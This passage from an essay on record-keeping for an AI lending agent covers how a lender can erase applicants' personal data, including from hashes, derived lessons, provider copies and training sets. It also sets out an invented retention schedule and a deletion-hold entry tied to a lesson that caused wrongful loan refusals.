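retrieved:    lesson L, version 1; decision D-10877
tenure group: under six months in current job
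decision:     decline
applicant:    [encrypted; key destroyed 2032-07-14]
```

Destroying the key also makes any encrypted backups unreadable, which helps because companies often cannot delete one person from an old backup. The hash chain stays valid if the lender computed the hashes from the encrypted text. The log still shows that, after reading L, the agent declined an applicant who was new to a job, so a researcher could count such cases.

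The method fails if anyone kept a copy of the key or the unencrypted text. The model provider received the text in readable form, and the search index for the agent's store holds a vector computed from the application, which can reveal part of the original text. The lender has to separately delete the vector and any copy the provider kept. It should also encrypt D-10877's details with that applicant's own key wherever they appear, including in the saved context of D-11204.

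### What a leftover hash can reveal

Some designs delete an entry but keep its hash, so the hash chain can still be verified. If the applicant kept her own copy of the record, the hash can prove that her copy matches the one the lender deleted. If nobody has a copy, the hash proves only that some entry existed.

Someone can also recover deleted text from its hash if the lender never added a random value to the entry before hashing it, or added one and kept it afterwards. A nine-digit identity number has only a billion possibilities, and a modern graphics card can hash all of them in about a second to find the match. The lender should therefore delete the random value along with the entry.

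The log also needs an entry for each deletion, giving its date and reason but not the deleted content. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a gap cannot tell whether the lender followed its schedule or hid something.

### Deletion that reaches lessons

Deleting a record from an agent's store may not remove the information, which can survive in summaries derived from the record. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in agent memory as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure". Deletion propagation, one of their proposed invariants, would require the lender to find the derived summaries too.

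L itself probably contains no personal data, since nobody can identify a borrower from "3 defaults in 20 loans". But a lesson based on fewer people might, such as "Decline the owner of the bakery in Mill Street". That lesson is about one person, so the lender would have to delete it with that person's file.

Recalculating lessons after each erasure could introduce errors. If 5 of the 17 borrowers who did not default asked for erasure, the store would show 3 defaults in 15 loans instead of 3 in 20, and the recorded default rate would rise from 15 to 20 per cent although the true rate had not changed. Borrowers who repaid have more reason to ask for erasure and face fewer legal obstacles, because the lender may still need a defaulter's file to recover the debt. The lender should save the anonymous totals before it deletes the files behind them, and should not recalculate the totals afterwards.

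### When the provider's copy expires

The model provider has the best independent copy of what the agent read, but usually deletes it soon. According to Darinor, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and doesn't keep it at all for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic reportedly also keeps old versions of an agent's memories for 30 days.

If the lender's provider also used a 30-day default, its copy of the 14 July request would have expired on 13 August, the day after the lender suspended L. By then, the provider would already have deleted its copies of most of the 900 decisions that retrieved L. If those decisions were spread evenly over time, only about 150 would have been less than 30 days old.

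A zero-retention agreement protects applicants better, but the provider can then never act as a second writer. The lender could partly make up for this by saving the text itself and depositing a hash of it with an outside party when it makes each decision, though the hash would not prove that the lender had saved the right text.

Lawsuits can also reach data that a company stores with a supplier. The law firm Anderson Kill says in *OpenAI's Discovery Dispute* (2025) that the ruling on ChatGPT's logs is relevant to any organisation that uses AI tools internally. The lender should check both the normal deletion date in its supplier contract and how the contract handles court orders.

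### Staff, training data and suppliers

Logs kept for a long time also record the work of the people who supervise the agent. Review R-0001 names J. Hill, and a few years of entries like this would show how quickly she works, how often managers overrule her and which colleagues disagree with her. If the lender used the entries to rate her performance, it would be using the audit trail for a new purpose, and she might start approving lessons to avoid a record of lost arguments. The lender can tell staff in advance that it will use the entries to check reviews and investigate faults, and not use them in appraisals.

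The 12,000 decisions would also be a convenient training set for a new model, but training is another new purpose and is harder to reverse than storing a lesson. It would build the 240 wrongful refusals into the model's parameters, and suspending L would not remove them. If a borrower later asked for erasure, the lender could delete her file but would have no simple way to remove its influence on the model. At minimum, the lender should exclude the decisions for which the system retrieved L and those that copied them, and record which entries it used for training.

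When a lender changes vendors, it may be unclear who owns the store. If a vendor hosts the agent on the lender's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR lets the lender choose whether the vendor returns or deletes the personal data when the contract ends. That right doesn't clearly extend to L, which is not personal data, or to the vendor's retrieval settings. Both parties might claim L, the vendor because its software produced it and the lender because it came from the lender's loans.

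The contract should therefore entitle the lender to every lesson, every log and the settings in use at the time, in a format that other software can read. It should also require the vendor to delete its own copies, because L could otherwise influence another customer's agent. Search vectors are usually useless to a different system, so the lender needs the original text. Darinor also advises recording the version of the log format, the harness and the model in every entry, because an old log may be impossible to interpret without them.

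### A schedule for the lender

The schedule below is invented. It assumes that applicants in the lender's country have six years to sue, and that no statutory minimum period is longer.

| Record | Agent can retrieve it for | Lender keeps it as evidence for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused application and its decision record | 30 days | Six years from the decision | The agent needs it only to recognise repeat applications, but the applicant may sue |
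| Approved application, with decision and outcome records | Two years after the outcome is final | Six years after the loan closes | Older outcomes are a poor guide to new borrowers |
| Full text sent to the model | Never | One year, or six years for a random 3 per cent | Replays need it while the model is still available |
| Lessons and the totals behind them | 28 days, unless new outcomes support renewal | No fixed limit | They explain past decisions and identify nobody |
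| Loan files behind a lesson | As for approved applications | At least until the last decision that used the lesson expires | A court may want to check the totals |
| Review records | Never | As long as the decisions affected, with names replaced by job titles after two years | Reviewers have privacy too |
| Deletion entries and hashes | Never | As long as any part of the log | They show that gaps were planned |

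Keeping a random 3 per cent of the full texts is a compromise between deleting them all after a year and keeping them all for six. Of the first 12,000 decisions, the lender would keep 360 full texts. About 7 of these would come from the 240 wrongful refusals, and the chance of keeping none of the 240 is below one in a thousand. An investigator could therefore still discover the pattern in 2031. An applicant outside the sample would have only her shorter decision record, which would still list L.

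The rule for loan files prevents lenders from deleting them too early. Suppose the loan behind O-0131 closed in March 2026. Under the ordinary rule, the lender would delete its file in March 2032, but people whom the agent refused because of L could sue until August 2032. The lender should remove names and contact details from such files for the extra months, because checking the totals doesn't require them.

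Any complaint should suspend the schedule for the records it concerns. The lender can record this as a separate (invented) entry:

```
id:          H-0001
type:        deletion hold
opened:      2026-08-06 14:20
reason:      complaint about decision D-11204
covers:      lesson L; 900 decisions that retrieved it;
             outcome records of 20 loans
provider:    asked to keep its copies from 2026-07-07 onwards
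erasure:     a person decides any request affecting these records
next review: 2026-11-06
```

The hold needs a review date because, if nobody reviews it, the records will be kept permanently. The request to the provider is urgent because, under a 30-day default, the provider would delete its copy of the 7 July calls that week.

Some harm will be discovered after every personal record has been deleted. If an applicant refused in 2026 asked the lender about it in 2035, she could still see L and the totals behind it, and learn that the agent had turned away people new to their jobs because of 3 defaults. But she could not find out from the lender's records whether she was refused for that reason.
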